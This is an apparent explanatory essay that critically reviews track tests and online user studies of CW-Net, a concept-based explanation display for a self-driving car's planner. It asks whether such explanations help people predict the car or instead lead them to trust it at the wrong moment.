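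The parked cars therefore look like the better explanation, though two details weaken the case for CW-Net. The model in this test had no concept for a pick-up zone, so the display could not have supported the driver's original idea even if that idea had been right. These tests also used a different version of the network, in which the classifier ran alongside the original reward layer and had no influence on the path, so its explanation was post hoc. The explanation still led the driver to a useful experiment, which suggests that an explanation doesn't have to be built in to help someone find a fault.

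At another spot, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team took the cone away, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of speeds and scores.

Removing the cone showed that the driver's theory was wrong. It didn't show what made an empty stretch of track look like one with a stopped vehicle, and CW-Net can't show that either. A network with stored cases might have retrieved a training scene with a similar kerb or shadow, which would have given the engineers a possible cause to investigate. Across all the track data, scores above 50% for the stopped-vehicle concept were associated with falling speed, so a driver could at least use the score to anticipate the next unexplained stop.

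The cyclist test was the most worrying, even though the car stopped safely every time. The driver was told to switch on self-driving while approaching the cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over time the driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked.

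The driver saw only a low score, and engineers later found that the planner wasn't configured to detect the cyclist, although MIT credits the explanations with revealing this. The display also couldn't explain the stop, because the backup system stopped the car and CW-Net explains only the planner. The display was useful here because the score didn't fit the driver's account that the car had seen a cyclist and stopped for them.

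All three events depended on the planner having many faults. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes it as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. A better planner would surprise its driver less often, so the driver would look at many uneventful readings for each useful one. The track tests also had no comparison driver without the display. Such a driver might have worked out the role of the parked cars by trying the car in a few different places.

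### Online studies of the same events

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net's explanations on 120 people. Average agreement with a mistaken belief about the car was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them, so the explanations can weaken a wrong belief. But a person who no longer believes that the cone stopped the car may still be unable to predict where the car will stop next.

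The final paper reports two other studies that also test prediction. In one, nine drivers and engineers from Motional and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three track events. They chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same video with CW-Net's explanation and answered again.

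Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others understood the car's reasons better afterwards. Kenny and colleagues counted people as improved if they switched from the wrong reason to the right one or only became less confident in the wrong one, so some of them may still have been wrong. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions, which supports the idea that learning the car's reasons helps people predict what it will do.

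This study had no control group, and the researchers used only events in which the driver's first guess had been wrong and the explanation had pointed towards the truth. Viewers had two reasons to choose from, so anyone who switched answers whenever the display favoured the other one would do very well. The researchers would have needed some videos with a misleading explanation to see whether people were thinking about the car or just following the screen.

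The other study did have a control group. Motional's safety driver drove around Las Vegas by hand for several hours while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked out six surprising events, such as an unnecessary stop, and six ordinary ones. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 99, of whom 51 saw the concept scores with each video and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead.

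After each video the screen went blank and people answered six yes-or-no questions. Four were about what information the car was using, one was about why it was acting as it did, and one was about what it would do if something changed. This method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The table gives the advantage of the people who saw concepts, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$):

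| Question | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What information is the car using? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

In surprising events, all three advantages were statistically significant. The bottom row comes closest to testing prediction. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.61 means a randomly chosen person who saw concepts would outscore a randomly chosen person from the control group about 67% of the time. The paper's confidence interval corresponds to a range of 56% to 76%. The display clearly helped, but many people without it still predicted the car better than many people with it.

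The larger advantage in the top row is less impressive, because the display practically contains the answer. Someone who has just seen a high score for "close to another vehicle" can say that the car is taking that other vehicle into account. The control group saw speed and steering readings, which don't help in this way.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no significant harm in ordinary events, but the estimated effect on understanding the car's reasons was −0.51. With groups of this size, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.012, which was no longer significant after a correction for testing several things at once. The correction is sensible, but the possible harm still matters because the estimate is nearly as large as the gain in prediction, and most driving is ordinary. One possible reason for the harm is that people invent a cause for routine behaviour when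 an irrelevant concept has a high score. Another study with more ordinary scenes could check whether the harm is real.

Another difficulty is that a person was driving the car in these videos. The researchers chose moments when the person's driving looked like one of the planner's known mistakes. Participants were asked what the car would do when driving itself, which the recordings don't show. The correct answers presumably came from the researchers' understanding of the planner, and participants who saw CW-Net's concepts were more likely to agree with that understanding.

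Kenny and colleagues wanted a general comparison between concepts and no explanation, and they didn't test any other kind of explanation. The study doesn't show whether a photograph of a stored scene would have worked better than a label, or whether the same people would have done just as well after reading "this car often stops beside parked vehicles" once before the drive. Reading it beforehand wouldn't distract anyone on the road. To learn whether cases help, researchers could show one group the label, another a stored scene, and a third a scene chosen at random.

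### Having time to use an explanation

None of these studies measured accidents, and The Rundown AI notes that CW-Net has not been shown to reduce crashes. On the track, the backup system would have saved the cyclist regardless of what the driver understood. In the online studies, a wrong prediction had no consequences. A simulator study could come closer to measuring safety by letting people take over whenever they expected a mistake, then counting the collisions and unnecessary interventions.

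The Pong study by Huang and colleagues came closer to this in one respect. Its final phase put people in the position of a user who has decided to deploy the program and is now supervising it. A supervisor has to notice a mistake in time to do something about it, which is harder than answering correctly after the video has stopped.

According to The Rundown AI, the researchers acknowledge on the CW-Net project's website that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a commercial display must avoid distracting them. If a driver takes two seconds to read and understand the display at 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in that time.

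The percentages are hard to read because different labels have different thresholds. When choosing videos for the Las Vegas study, the researchers used the track data to set the threshold at 50% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 94% for "close to another vehicle". A score of 60% for a stopped vehicle was a warning, but 90% for a nearby vehicle was not. Drivers can't be expected to remember these thresholds, so the display could instead light up a label when its score passes the right one.

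Researchers can easily record reading time. *ReShap* (2026), a study of interpretable game-playing agents, gave 50 people a decision tree and some scenes from Ms. Pac-Man, and timed how long they took to work out which action the tree would choose. Following written rules is a different task from judging whether a situation resembles a stored case, but timing passengers in the same way would show whether they understand a stored example of a bend faster than a label. This seems possible, since people take in pictures quickly.

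### Trusting the car at the wrong moment

An explanation can also make people trust an agent when they shouldn't. Studies often miss this because they ask for a single overall rating of trust. *ReShap* asked for one on a five-point scale after all four trials. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers often use such ratings without connecting them to how well the system performs. In its experiment, 418 people from a representative British sample judged 15 cases with help from a program that classifies skin lesions.

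Two passengers may both rate a car four out of five, even though one trusts it on dry roads and watches it closely on ice, while the other relaxes on ice because the car has a display. Only the first passenger is likely to take over in time. To tell them apart, a study has to ask about each situation separately, as Vamshi and Yang did with their safety ratings.

The greatest danger is a sensible explanation for an action that is about to go wrong. For example, the car might approach a parked lorry with the display reading "approaching stopped vehicle: 95%", but have chosen a path that brakes ten metres too late. The label is correct and the planner did use it. The driver will probably conclude that the car is going to stop in time, and may wait longer before braking than they would have without a display. A stored picture of the car stopping safely behind another lorry could be even more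 reassuring.

The published studies provide little evidence about this situation. In the parked-car event, the explanation was plausible, but the mistake was an unnecessary stop that everyone could see. At the cone, the explanation referred to a vehicle that wasn't there. With the cyclist, the score was suspiciously low. Vamshi and Yang included real failures, but their participants saw the same prototypes for every scene, so nobody saw a convincing match for the failed action.

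Researchers could easily test for this by collecting videos of the car approaching a stopped lorry. The car would brake in time in some and too late in others, but all would have the same high score for the same label. Some people would see the label, some a stored case and some nothing, and each video would continue until the viewer pressed a brake pedal or the car reached the lorry. If people without an explanation braked in time in 60% of the dangerous approaches and people with one in only 40%, the explanation would have made them less safe, even if they answered every question about the car's reasons correctly.
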